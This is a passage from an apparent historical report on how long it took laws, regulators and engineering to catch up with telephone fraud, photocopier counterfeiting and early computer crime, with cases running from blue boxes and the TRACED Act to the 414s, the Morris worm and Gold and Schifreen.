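Parliament likewise left telephone swindles to the general law of fraud. Perhaps the closest Britain has come to a targeted law is a ban on most unsolicited calls about pensions, which took effect in January 2019 in response to pension scams. The statute lag, measured from Danks, is about 135 years, though fraudsters could go to prison throughout that period.

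### The American gap between mail and wire

The United States had a more serious gap. Each state had its own law against obtaining money by false pretences, but when a swindler telephoned from another state, the police faced the same problems with state borders that they had with car thieves. A federal offence would have helped, but although Congress had created one for fraud by post in 1872, it did not create one for fraud by wire until 1952.

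The purpose of the 1872 law partly explains the difference. The law applied to anyone who planned a fraud that involved corresponding by post and who then posted or collected a letter to carry it out, whether or not the fraud succeeded. The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and eighteen months in prison, and the judge had to set the punishment according to how far the offender had abused the post office.

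That last instruction looks odd in a law against cheating people. Doyle (2011), in *Mail and Wire Fraud*, gives the usual explanation of the law, that Congress wanted to stop city swindlers from using the mail to cheat country people. Abrams (2021), in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*, argues that its drafters mainly wanted to protect the postal system itself. In 1866 the Post Office's solicitor had complained about fraudulent lotteries that depended on the mail. Congress didn't remove the language about harm to the post office until 1909, apparently without realising how much it was changing. Abrams explains the sentencing rule better, although the bill's sponsor also talked about protecting innocent people from "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions".

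If Abrams is right, that may help explain why nobody extended the law when the telephone arrived, since a swindler who made a telephone call didn't harm the post office.

The mail fraud law still caught some people who used telephones. "Boiler rooms", offices where salespeople telephone strangers to sell them dubious investments, emerged between 1920 and 1940. The United States Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1* describes them as selling through the mail, and a single letter sent to further the scheme could make it a federal crime. In 1937 postal inspectors obtained 638 convictions for mail fraud of all kinds. The law also covered false promises about the future, such as a salesman's promise that an oil well would make its investors rich. In 1896 the Supreme Court had rejected the argument that the law was limited to the old crime of false pretences, which defendants said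 did not cover such promises.

Existing laws therefore covered some telephone fraud during those eighty years. The remaining gap mattered most for swindlers who worked across state lines and sent nothing by post.

### *Rose v. United States*

Congress closed the gap in 1952 by amending the law on communications. The amendment made it a crime to send "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" between states by wire, radio or television to carry out a fraud. It borrowed most of its other wording from the mail fraud law. But it didn't mention the telephone, and Congress had been thinking mainly of fraudulent radio broadcasts.

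Prosecutors charged Phillip Rose with using an interstate telephone call in a scheme to obtain money by false pretences. He argued that the new law applied only to radio and telegraph messages, and cited the debates in Congress as proof. The trial court disagreed and convicted him, and he appealed.

The appeal court upheld the conviction in 1955. Judge Bratton's opinion in *Rose v. United States* accepted that the law did not contain the word "telephone" and that its primary purpose had been to prevent radio fraud. But the law plainly forbade sending sounds along an interstate wire to carry out a fraud, and a telephone call sends sounds along a wire. Nothing in the debates showed that Congress had wanted to leave telephones out.

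This is good evidence for Dickinson's view that general wording lets courts deal with uses the legislature wasn't thinking about. Settling the question took three years and one appeal, while the Supreme Court took 38 years to settle the meaning of "stolen" in the Dyer Act. But Congress had to pass the general law first, because before 1952 even a judge as willing as Bratton would have had no federal wire fraud law to interpret.

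It also makes the American statute lag harder to state. From the first boiler room, which opened sometime between 1920 and 1940, to the 1952 law, the lag was 12 to 32 years. American telephone swindles probably began earlier, since Danks had the idea in 1883. If a law about radio fraud doesn't count as targeting the telephone, the lag runs to the telemarketing laws of 1994 and is at least 54 years.

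### Phone phreaks and stolen calls

*Cheating the Telephone*, a newspaper report from about 1930, describes callers in Yorkshire who had found a way to use public call boxes without paying. After many complaints, and without a new law, the Post Office altered the mechanism. One of its engineers said this had stopped the trick.

The "phone phreaks" of the 1960s and 1970s learned to make free long-distance calls by imitating the tones that American exchanges used to signal to each other. Many used a home-made device called a blue box. Accounts usually say that the telephone company first discovered a blue box in 1961, though some date the technique to the mid-1960s.

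According to a common account, American phreaks were generally not prosecuted before 1990, because the police lacked both laws and expertise. That year the Secret Service carried out Operation Sundevil, a series of raids on people suspected of credit card and calling card fraud.

The part about laws is wrong, because the 1952 wire fraud law already covered blue boxes: a phreak sent false signals along a wire to cheat the telephone company. In *Hanna v. United States* (1968), a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of a Florida man for using one. John Draper, the most famous phreak, was on probation for wire fraud by the end of 1972, and a string of similar cases followed in the mid-1970s. Counting from 1961, the prosecution lag was at most seven years and the statute lag was minus nine, although nobody in Congress in 1952 can have had blue boxes in mind.

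The claim that prosecutions were rare is harder to dismiss. A few dozen reported cases could easily cover only a tiny fraction of the people who made free calls, and nobody knows how many phreaks there were. Some of the early defendants were also bookmakers, who used blue boxes to avoid call charges and billing records, so the authorities had more reason to pursue them than to pursue curious teenagers.

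Telephone companies had trouble gathering evidence, too. In *Bubis v. United States* (1967), the company had recorded a suspected blue box user's calls for months. The appeal court ruled that this went far beyond what the company needed to protect itself from fraud, and that prosecutors could not use the recordings. So the legal obstacle before 1990 came from the rules on wiretapping rather than the lack of an offence.

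Engineers eventually made the blue box useless. In 1976 AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began moving the signals between exchanges onto separate circuits that callers couldn't reach. The change took years because equipment had to be replaced exchange by exchange. There is no series of figures from which to date a lasting fall in blue-box fraud.

Thieves could also steal calls by using someone else's telephone credit card number. This did not require imitating tones, so a redesigned signalling system could not prevent it. Time's *Fraud on the phone* describes a 2,578-page bill that charged Jane Landenberger of Bedford, New York, $109,504.86 for some 17,000 calls that other people had made with her card number. Congress had covered stolen account numbers of this kind in a 1984 law on "access devices", which the Secret Service relied on for Sundevil.

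### Telemarketing, robocalls and false numbers

By the 1990s a boiler room could call people all over the country, and Congress and regulators began to write rules specifically for the telephone. Rosenblatt (1997), in *Mail & wire fraud*, describes the older fraud laws as a "stop-gap" that prosecutors used until Congress passed more specific ones. Congress did so for telephone sales in 1994, when it raised the penalties for telemarketing fraud, especially fraud that targeted people over 55.

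These are the main rules that followed or came shortly before:

| Year | Rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Restricted automatic dialling and recorded voices, and let people sue for $500 per illegal call |
| 1995 | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Banned lies in sales calls and made sellers disclose the cost and terms |
| 2010 | Truth in Caller ID Act | Banned displaying a false number in order to defraud or harm someone |
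| 2019 | TRACED Act | Made phone companies verify callers' numbers, and gave regulators more time to bring cases |

The 1991 Act was mainly a response to public annoyance at automated calls, and even an honest business could break it by playing a recorded advertisement. The Act was not aimed specifically at fraud, but it has proved useful against fraudsters who use recordings. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, applied it to AI-generated voices.

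The Telemarketing Sales Rule directly targeted deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, wrote it under a law that also let state attorneys general sue in federal court. A state that won a case in its own courts could stop a boiler room from calling only its own residents, whereas a federal court could shut the business down nationwide. In 2003 the FTC added a national list of people who didn't want sales calls, and in 2009 it banned most recorded sales calls.

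Dishonest businesses had little reason to obey these rules. The sellers who checked the do-not-call list before dialling were mostly ones who would not have defrauded anyone. The rules did give the authorities an easier case to prove, because they could sue over an illegal recorded call without showing that anyone had lost money.

Services that let callers choose which number appeared on the other person's screen were on sale in the United States by about 2004. Congress passed a law against false caller identification around six years later, in 2010. Whether showing a different number is illegal depends on the caller's intent, so a doctor who calls a patient from home may show the surgery's number, but a fraudster may not show a bank's. The ban did not cover callers outside the United States until Congress extended it in 2018.

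The TRACED Act relied more on engineering. It required a system in which the phone company where a call begins attaches a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number. The company at the other end checks the signature before the phone rings, and can block the call or label it as suspicious. Large phone companies had to have the system working on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021.

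The system has some obvious gaps. A signature shows only that a number is genuine, so a fraudster who rents a real number can get a valid signature. Older parts of the network can't carry signatures. When a call comes from abroad, the American company that brings it into the country may know only which foreign company handed it over.

### Cheap calls and foreign callers

In 1884 a telephone subscriber in Edinburgh threatened to give up his telephone because the first public call boxes would let anybody off the street ring him for a penny. He was right that the price of a call affected who would make one.

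The price of a call can determine whether a fraud is profitable. Suppose a fraudster makes a million calls and one in 10,000 succeeds, bringing in $500 each time, or $50,000 in total. At ten cents a call, the campaign costs $100,000 and loses money. At one cent a call, it costs $10,000 and makes a profit of $40,000, even though nearly everyone recognises the fraud and hangs up. Internet calling brought prices down to one cent and below, and dialling software removed most of the labour.

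Cheap international calls also let fraudsters work from countries where American police have no authority. In 2016 American prosecutors charged 61 people and companies over call centres in Ahmedabad, India, whose staff pretended to be tax officials and threatened people with arrest. The prosecutors won convictions against two dozen people in the United States, many of whom had collected and moved the money, but they could not reach most of the defendants in India. Hitesh Patel, who ran one of the call centres, was caught because he flew to Singapore in 2018, and Singapore extradited him to the United States.

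Fines have worked even less well. In March 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had ordered robocallers to pay $208 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790. Some of those callers were in the United States, so the difficulty of collecting from abroad wasn't the only problem. A company that consists of a rented server and a bank account can close before the FCC collects the fine.

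The criminal law already covers these frauds, as it does pig butchering. The number of attempts and the cost of catching the person responsible have changed since Danks's time.

### Did any of the rules bring a lasting fall?

The best evidence of improvement is the drop in complaints about unwanted calls. The FTC received about five million of these complaints in the 2021 fiscal year. It received about 48% fewer, or roughly 2.6 million, in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The timing fits the TRACED Act, whose deadline for verifying numbers fell near the end of the 2021 fiscal year, but not the earlier rules, which had been in force for ten to thirty years when complaints stood at five million.

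The fall in complaints may not mean a lasting fall in fraud. Complaints rose again in 2025. Some complaints are about calls that were merely annoying, and people may stop complaining if they think it does no good.

Losses, by contrast, have risen. Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, about five times as much as in 2020, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Losses to impostors, the kind of fraud Danks committed, came to $3.5 billion, nearly three times the FTC's 2020 figure. Both totals include fraud by text, email and social media, so they can't show whether telephone fraud grew. Some of the rise also comes from a sharp increase in reports of losses above $100,000, so the total could grow even if the number of victims didn't.

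Fraudsters seem to be relying less on calls. Phone calls were the second most common way for them to contact people in 2024, after email, by the FTC's count. In 2025 text messages were the most common, and fraud that began on social media caused the largest losses, as PYMNTS reported in *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Those losses were eight times as high as in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

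Complaints to the National Consumers League, an American advocacy group, suggest the same thing. Its announcement *New Report* states that 26% of the complaints the League received in 2025 began with a phone call and 48% with websites or other internet platforms. The phone share had dropped by about two-fifths in a year. But the League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) covers only 1,376 complaints from people who chose to write in, so the size of that drop may not mean much.

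If calls have become less useful to fraudsters, number verification may be part of the reason, but cheap texts and social media advertisements would have drawn them away anyway. Verifying callers' numbers can't stop a fake advertisement on Facebook, though the 1952 law covers lies sent across state lines by text or over the internet as well as by telephone. On the figures so far, the control lag for American telephone fraud has not ended, at least 85 years after the boiler rooms.

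## Photocopiers and whether law or machine design did the work

Telephone companies ended the blue box by changing their equipment. Photocopier makers could try something similar, because a copier can contain a circuit that recognises banknotes. Counterfeiting was a crime long before anyone sold a photocopier, so prosecutors always had a law to use. It is less clear how much new statutes, new banknotes and new machines each added to the existing law.

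### Photocopied dollars in change machines

The earliest well-documented case comes from California. On the morning of 25 September 1967, the owner of a coin-operated laundry opened its change machine and found pieces of paper with one side of a dollar bill photocopied on them. At 1:45 a.m. a police officer had seen Steve Burkett and two other men around the machine and heard coins dropping. Three days later police found Burkett in a house with more photocopies and two real bills whose serial numbers matched those on the photocopies in the machine.

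A judge convicted Burkett under the state's general forgery law, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in March 1969, according to FindLaw's *The People v. Steve John Burkett*. The prosecution lag was therefore under eighteen months. Burkett's lawyers argued that a dollar bill was not a "bank bill or note", the term used in the forgery law. The court didn't have to decide whether it was, because the law also covered forging a seal or a person's handwriting, and the photocopies reproduced a bank's seal and two officials' signatures.

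Congress had passed a law in 1962 against cheating vending machines with slugs, paper and similar objects. It wasn't about copiers, so it counts as existing law here, but it fitted this trick better than the federal counterfeiting laws, which required an imitation good enough to fool an ordinary careful person. Robert Arley Johnson met that standard when he pasted together photocopies of both sides of a $10 and a $5 note and a magazine salesman accepted them, according to Lexplug's *United States v. Robert Arley Johnson*. The Ninth Circuit upheld that conviction in *United States v. Johnson* (1970), but held that three one-sided copies he was carrying were not counterfeits.

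Prosecutors made the same mistake in North Carolina, where police caught two men feeding one-sided photocopies into a change machine at a car wash. One officer could tell from a hundred feet away that the paper wasn't money. In *United States of America v. Robert Keith Ross* (1988), the Fourth Circuit overturned both men's convictions. It pointed out that the prosecutors could instead have used either of two laws already in force, the vending machine law or a broader counterfeiting provision that covered imitations made "in whole or in part".

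### From copied cheques to copied banknotes

Colour copiers were a more serious threat because their copies could fool people. 3M previewed the first one in 1968, Time reported. The Xerox 6500, which worked on plain paper, followed in May 1973, according to *Xerox 6500 color copier* on the enthusiast site Xerox Nostalgia.

By the mid-1970s the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Richard Thornburgh, knew of about a dozen frauds involving colour copiers. The examples in *Time* all involved copied cheques. A Los Angeles woman who had been fired cashed a dozen copies of her last pay cheque, and a man in Washington bought a $10,000 Cadillac with a copied cashier's cheque. The department urged Xerox to alter the machine. Xerox hesitated, and its spokesman remarked that nobody blames General Motors when bank robbers escape in a Chevrolet. *Color Xerography* (Ward, 1977) proposed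 a technical remedy, using ink that glows under ultraviolet light.

Copied banknotes don't appear in the official figures until later, probably because so few people had access to a good machine. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), by a National Research Council committee that advised the Treasury, reports that only two companies sold colour copiers in 1985, and the machines cost more than $40,000 each. By 1992 about 30,000 colour copiers were in use in the United States, and one model cost $13,500.

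The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, told the committee that the value of notes made on colour copiers and printers had doubled every year since 1989. Office copiers accounted for $1 million of counterfeits in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. The 1991 figure was only about 2% of the roughly $104 million in counterfeits passed or seized in the United States that year. Professionals with printing presses still made 90% of counterfeit notes.

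The share then grew quickly, but mostly because of computer printers. The Secret Service recorded 205 cases of ink-jet counterfeiting in the nine months to June 1993, having seen only a few such notes before. The average case involved about $320. Arrests over printer-made notes rose from 37 in 1995 to 4,500 in 2000, when these notes made up as much as 40% of seized counterfeits, according to the encyclopaedia article *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*. Some of the rise in arrests may reflect greater police attention, but the growing share of seizures suggests that the crime also spread.

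Courts had no trouble treating a good colour copy as a counterfeit. By September 1990 the Tenth Circuit (1990) was hearing Robert Bruning's appeal over his sentence. He had pleaded guilty to passing counterfeit $100 notes, and had owned a colour office copier and green ink. Bruning may not have been the first person convicted of this, but he pleaded guilty at most about twenty months after the start of 1989. Prosecutors had used the same charge against Johnson twenty years earlier.

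### What Congress changed in 1992

On 28 October 1992 Congress amended the law on counterfeiting plates. The law already prohibited making a plate that imitated an official one, or possessing such a plate in order to forge money. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the amendment extended "plate" to include any electronic method of acquiring, storing, sending or reproducing the image of a banknote. In 2001 Congress replaced this rather strained definition with a separate offence of making or possessing a digital image of money with intent to defraud.

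The amendment changed little for photocopied notes, because the same section already made it a crime to print, photograph or "in any other manner" make a likeness of American money without permission. It mattered more for someone who had scanned a note but not yet printed it, since police could now treat the computer file like an engraved plate.

According to the U.S. Code, Congress also made it a crime to possess a close imitation of any ink, watermark, thread or other security feature that the Treasury formally adopted for its notes. This provision came before the redesigned notes, so forgers who copied their new features were breaking an existing law.

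Such broad wording could also catch honest people. Congress therefore told the Treasury to make sure the law didn't unduly restrict businesses, hobbyists and the press. The Secret Service's *Color Illustrations of U.S. Currency* (1996), which permitted colour pictures of banknotes under certain conditions, did not appear until three and a half years later.

The statute lag depends heavily on which misuse starts the count.

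| First recorded misuse | Date | Lag to the 1992 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopied dollar bills in a change machine | 1967 | 25 years |
| Cheques forged on colour copiers | By 1977 | Does not apply, because the amendments did not cover ordinary private cheques |
| Banknotes forged on colour copiers | 1989 or earlier | At least 3 years |

Counted from the earliest documented misuse, the lag is 25 years for the photocopier as a whole and at least three years for counterfeiting on colour copiers, which is the better test. Courts were convicting counterfeiters throughout both periods, which supports Dickinson's view that general law covers most new crime.

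### Redesigning the banknotes

The Treasury began working on changes to its notes before copied banknotes had become a measurable problem. From 1983, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve commissioned studies of the threat, and in March 1986 the Treasury announced the first substantial changes to American notes in more than fifty years. The Los Angeles Times article *Copy Machines Get Too Good, U.S. to Alter Currency Design* describes a polyester thread inside the paper and lettering too small for copiers to reproduce. A copier records light reflected from the surface of a note, so it can't reproduce a thread that shows only when the note is held up to a light.

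The Treasury expected the first new notes in 15 to 18 months, but they arrived only with the 1990 series. By mid-1993, about half of all $50 and $100 notes had the thread. The National Research Council committee warned that better copiers would soon reproduce the tiny lettering, and recommended adding features such as watermarks and ink that changes colour when someone tilts the note. The redesigned notes, starting with the 1996 series, had both features.

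The committee worried less about professional counterfeiters than about office workers who copied a few notes after hours. Professionals made better counterfeits, but they printed so many and bought so much special equipment that the Secret Service could usually trace them. Thousands of office workers copying a few notes each would leave no pattern to follow. Since they had little chance of being caught, making the copies look obviously wrong would work better against them than the threat of prison.

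Redesign depends on people checking their money, though, and the committee found that Americans seldom did. They had a reason not to, because anyone who discovers a counterfeit must surrender it and bear the loss. Older notes also remained valid, so forgers could keep copying designs without the new features.

Some international evidence suggests that note design helps. Interpol told the committee that it rarely came across counterfeits of currencies with sophisticated security features, and that 87.6% of its cases involved American notes. But criminals would favour dollars anyway because people accept them almost everywhere. In the United States, printer-made counterfeits multiplied in the years after the redesign. The control lag had therefore not ended by 2000, eleven years after the Secret Service's figures begin, although counterfeiting might have been worse with the old notes.

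### Copiers that recognise money

Manufacturers built two kinds of protection into copiers. Copy detection recognises a banknote and prevents the machine from reproducing it. An identification mark is a hidden code on the printed page that investigators can use to trace the page to the machine that produced it. Like the immobiliser in a car, both work without any effort by the owner.

Some colour copiers could detect banknotes by 1993, but they recognised only a limited number of designs. The National Research Council committee thought that central banks should agree on a single feature that machines could detect on any country's notes. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, had set up a study group on colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, according to Currency News. It became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG). In May 2000 the G10 governors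 authorised the group to develop a system for personal computers. The system relies on a digital watermark in the note's design. Adobe included it in its Photoshop image editor in October 2003.

Canon put identification technology into some of its colour copiers during the 1990s. *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies* (Shell, 1999) describes a case in which police seized bundles of counterfeit Canadian $5 and $20 notes at a residence. Investigators decoded the marks on the notes and linked the notes to a particular copier. They already suspected that copier, so the case shows that the marks can help prove guilt, but not that they can lead police to an unknown forger.

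Neither protection required a general statute, largely because so few organisations had to agree. Central banks control banknote design, and in 1992 only 21 companies made colour copiers and printers. A circuit that recognises money adds little to the price of a $13,500 copier. The committee was less hopeful about ink-jet printers, because many lacked the necessary electronics and adding them would have made the printers much more expensive. For software, Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks provided their detection code free.

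The CBCDG calls adoption voluntary and says companies took part because counterfeiting harms their customers. The companies may also have wanted to avoid government action. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that some countries were considering legislation, import restrictions and preferences in government purchasing. The National Research Council committee had also suggested that Congress might require identification marks if they proved cost-effective. Xerox had been reluctant to change its copier in the 1970s, when it faced no such threat.

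It is hard to tell how many counterfeits these measures prevented. Forgers moved from copiers to ink-jet printers during the 1990s, perhaps because the copiers had better protection, but the printers were also far cheaper and far more common.

### The cost of secret marks

Copy detection affects only people who try to reproduce a banknote, and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says its system can't track users. Identification marks, however, can appear on every page, so the code that identifies a counterfeiter's copier could also identify the one used for an anonymous political leaflet or a leaked memo. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, decoded tiny yellow dots on pages from one Xerox printer and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

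Companies adopted the marks privately, so buyers had no chance to object, and no legislature had to decide who could read the marks or for what purpose. A statute requiring the marks would at least have been public. The extent of the harm is unknown because manufacturers and police don't routinely publish how often they decode a page.

Secrecy also made the marks less useful against crime. The National Research Council committee expected them to be an excellent deterrent to casual counterfeiters once the public knew about them, but an office worker who has never heard of the marks has no reason to fear them. Keeping the technical details of copy detection secret is easier to justify, because publishing them could help people defeat it. But the Federal Reserve wouldn't even disclose how many companies used its detection code, citing confidentiality agreements.

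### Photocopying and copyright

Far more people used photocopiers to copy books and journals than to copy money. In 1968 Williams & Wilkins, a publisher of medical journals, sued the United States because two government medical libraries were copying articles for researchers. One of the libraries, at the National Institutes of Health, filled about 86,000 requests for copies in 1970. The Court of Claims decided in 1973, by four votes to three, that the copying was fair use, which needs no permission. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1975, which left that decision in place.

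The Copyright Act of 1976 wrote fair use into statute. It let libraries make single copies for researchers, but it did not let them copy so systematically that the copies replaced subscriptions.

This report doesn't count the copying as misuse. A librarian who copies an article for a doctor deceives nobody and forges nothing, and the publisher still has its journal. That would be true even if the libraries had lost. The dispute was about who should pay for a useful service. Unlike the medical libraries, someone who sells thousands of pirated textbooks is closer to a thief. *Public Law 102-561* (1992), enacted on the same day as the counterfeiting amendments, set a penalty of up to five years in prison for some large-scale copying.

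If all infringement did count, the photocopier's statute lag would seem much shorter than the 25 years for counterfeiting. It would be eight years from the lawsuit to the 1976 Act, or at most seventeen from 1959, when Xerox introduced its first successful office copier. No prosecution lag could be given for the libraries, because the publisher lost. The shorter statute lag would also be misleading, because much of what the 1976 Act did was specify which copies libraries were allowed to make.

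## Computer and early internet crime, and the effect of failed prosecutions

Theft law was hard to apply to computer crime because it usually required a thief to take something away, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Defendants argued this in court, and a few won. Most early computer crime statutes, however, were not a response to those failed prosecutions.

### The first cases and Florida's law

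The first federal prosecution for a computer crime in the United States took place in 1966, according to the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration's *Computer Crime* (1979), a manual for prosecutors. Milo Arthur Bennett worked for a firm that did computing for the National City Bank of Minneapolis, where he had an account. He programmed the computer to ignore his overdraft, according to a 1972 magazine article quoted in Zeltser's *Early Discussions of Computer Security in the Media* (2006). The newspaper article *Criminals con the computer* adds that Bennett was 21 and used a "patch", a small change to the program that checked for overdrawn accounts. Federal law already prohibited false entries in bank records, so prosecutors did not need a computer crime statute.

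The manual dates the first recorded abuse of a computer to 1958, but Bennett's case is the earliest in which these accounts describe what the person did.

When researchers for the manual interviewed prosecutors, most at first said they had never handled a computer crime, then remembered several that they had filed as something else. Prosecutors had found an existing law for every case that came to their attention, though some were hard to fit. The manual advised prosecutors to play down the computer in court and rely on whichever criminal law the judge knew best.

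This supports the view that old law usually suffices, but only for crimes that reached a prosecutor. Businesses reported few computer crimes, and many complained that prosecutors refused the cases they did report.

Whether existing law applied could also depend on luck. In the mid-1970s Bertram Seidlitz copied software from a computer in Maryland that served the Federal Energy Administration. A 1977 article quoted by Zeltser says that prosecutors could convict him only because he had dialled in from his office in Virginia. The call crossed a state line, so the 1952 wire fraud law applied. A second charge, transporting stolen property between states, failed because the software never left the victim's computer. Kalat's *Nervous System*, a short history of the federal legislation, mistakenly says that the whole prosecution failed for this reason.

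Florida passed the first state law on computer crime in 1978, and it took effect on 1 August (Nugent, 1991, *State Computer Crime Statutes*). The vote was unanimous. *Computer Hackers Follow A Guttman-Like Progression* (Hollinger, 1988) traces the law to a fraud at the Flagler dog track near Miami, where employees had used a computer to print false winning tickets. Newspapers had reported the fraud widely in 1977.

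Printing false betting tickets was already fraud. Florida's legislators acknowledged in their computer crime statute, published on the Florida Senate website, that other laws might cover various computer crimes, but they called a "supplemental and additional statute" desirable. Prosecutors seem not to have needed it for some time. Kalat reports that Milton Wessel, a lawyer who opposed a federal version, told Congress that nobody had yet been prosecuted under Florida's law.

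Florida passed its law about a year after the dog-track fraud, but the statute lag for computer crime is measured from Bennett's fraud in 1966. The first targeted law that applied in Minneapolis was Minnesota's, passed in 1982, so the lag was sixteen years. The lag to the first federal law was eighteen years. The control lag is unknown because nobody kept a consistent count of computer crimes in those years.

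### Where theft law failed

Nugent found that most courts had little trouble applying old offences to computers. A Texas court upheld the conviction of a man who stole 59 programs and tried to sell them for $5 million, because state law defined property to include "all writings of every description". Another man used a NASA computer for his own business and argued that computer time was a mere "philosophical concept". A federal court held that it was a thing of value.

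Three prosecutions did fail for lack of a computer crime statute, and in each the defendant had used an employer's or university's computer without permission:

- **Lund, Virginia.** A graduate student at Virginia Tech worked on his thesis on the university's computer and charged the cost to various departments. In 1977 the state's supreme court overturned his conviction for larceny, because computer time was not goods and nobody could carry it away.
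- **Weg, New York.** A programmer for the city's Board of Education used its computer for private profit. The law he was charged under protected "business, commercial or industrial equipment", and in 1982 a court held that a school board's computer was none of these.
- **McGraw, Indiana.** An Indianapolis city employee kept records for a private sales business on the city's computer. The city paid a flat rate for the computer and had capacity to spare, so in 1985 the state's supreme court held that he had deprived it of nothing. It compared him to a mechanic who borrows the employer's hammer.

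Nugent suspects the judges were reluctant to impose severe penalties when the victims had lost no money. That seems right for McGraw, whose employer had already fired him. It is less convincing for Lund, because the departments were charged for his computer time. The Virginia court seems to have taken the word "goods" literally, as criminal courts generally should.

### The 414s

In 1982 and 1983, six young men from Milwaukee, aged 16 to 22, broke into dozens of computers across the United States. They called themselves the 414s, after Milwaukee's area code. They dialled into systems over telephone lines and tried the standard passwords printed in the manufacturers' manuals, which many administrators had never changed.

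One of the computers belonged to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, but this machine held nothing secret. The break-in became public on 11 August 1983, according to Creative Computing (1984). The film *WarGames*, about a teenager who nearly starts a nuclear war by hacking into a military computer, had opened that June. *Newsweek* put 17-year-old Neal Patrick, a member of the group, on its cover, and he testified before Congress in September.

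Three of the older members admitted making harassing telephone calls. One of them, Timothy Winslow, recalled in CNN's *1980s teen computer hacker tells story* (2015) that the maximum penalty was six months in prison and a $500 fine. Wisconsin, where he lived, had passed a computer crime law in 1982, although he attributes the odd charge to the absence of any laws on hacking. Federal prosecutors considered charging the group with wire fraud, a felony, according to a filmmaker interviewed in WPR's *Documentary tells story of Milwaukee teens who became computer hacking pioneers*. The prosecutors seem to have chosen the lesser charge partly to avoid ruining the young men's lives.

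The prosecution therefore succeeded, but the charge looked very minor given the publicity. Congress passed the first federal computer crime law on 12 October 1984, 428 days after the Los Alamos break-in became public.

That is quick, but legislators had earlier bills to build on. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977. It never passed, but Florida, Arizona and three other states based their laws on it. Kalat recounts that Bill Nelson, who had written Florida's law, then entered Congress and proposed federal bills that repeatedly stalled. The U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on one of them in September 1982, almost a year before the 414s became publicly known.

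The 1984 law would have covered only part of what the group did. The law made it a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to obtain financial or credit records or to interfere with a government computer. It might have covered Los Alamos, but another victim, the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, was neither a bank nor part of the government.

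The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that filled this gap, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), used the hospital as its main example. The group had gained access to the radiation treatment records of 6,000 patients and could have altered their doses, but only deleted some billing records, by accident, at a cost of about $1,500. The Act, which became law on 16 October 1986, made it a felony for an outsider to damage data if the loss reached $1,000 or if the damage might affect somebody's medical care.

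The committee quoted the Justice Department's complaint that prosecutors had to force "the square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft". But the Congressional Budget Office, in a letter printed in the same report, expected no significant change in law enforcement because the department was already pursuing these crimes under other laws. Organisations surveyed by the American Bar Association mostly wanted a federal statute, but they thought better security in private business would prevent more crime. The 414s had collected unchanged passwords, which suggests the organisations were right about security.

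### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It got in by guessing passwords, exploiting faults in two common network programs and using settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. Morris had meant it to spread quietly. He designed the worm not to install itself on a computer that reported already having a copy, but he worried that administrators would fake this report to protect their machines, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers stopped working. By a common estimate the worm infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet.

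Morris had broken a federal law that was two years old. Forty-eight states had also passed computer crime laws in the decade before the worm, and Nugent thinks Morris could probably have been prosecuted in every state it entered. A jury convicted him under the 1986 Act on 22 January 1990, less than fifteen months after he released the worm. His sentence was three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

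The statute was still open to argument. It punished anyone who "intentionally" accessed a computer without authorisation and thereby caused damage. Morris said he had intended the access but not the damage. The appeal court held in 1991 that intending the access was enough. It relied partly on the Act's history. Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" to protect people who opened someone else's files by mistake, and Morris's access was deliberate.

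The senators who drafted the Act were thinking of teenagers breaking into computers by telephone, and the committee never discussed worms. The Act still covered worms because it defined the offence by its result, which was damage following unauthorised access. The statute lag of minus two years is therefore not evidence that Congress foresaw them.

### Gold and Schifreen

Britain had no computer crime statute when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel in 1984. Prestel was British Telecom's information and message service, which customers reached by telephone. Schifreen found that an account number consisting entirely of twos had the password 1234. The account belonged to an engineer and eventually gave the two men access to the whole system, including the Duke of Edinburgh's mailbox. They said they had wanted to expose the weak security.

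Prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. The Act defined a forged "instrument" to include a disk, tape or other device holding recorded or stored information. The prosecution argued that by typing someone else's password, the men had briefly turned part of Prestel's memory into a false instrument. A jury convicted them in 1986, and the judge fined them £750 and £600.

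The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 1987, calling the case a "Procrustean attempt" to fit the facts to an unsuitable Act. On 21 April 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. Prestel's computer held a password only while checking it, then erased it. The judges thought "recorded" and "stored" implied something that lasted longer.

Existing law covered some computer misuse, since English courts had already treated erasing a computer program as criminal damage. But Gold and Schifreen had mostly looked around, and the Court of Appeal said that getting into a database by a trick was not a crime and that Parliament would have to legislate to make it one.

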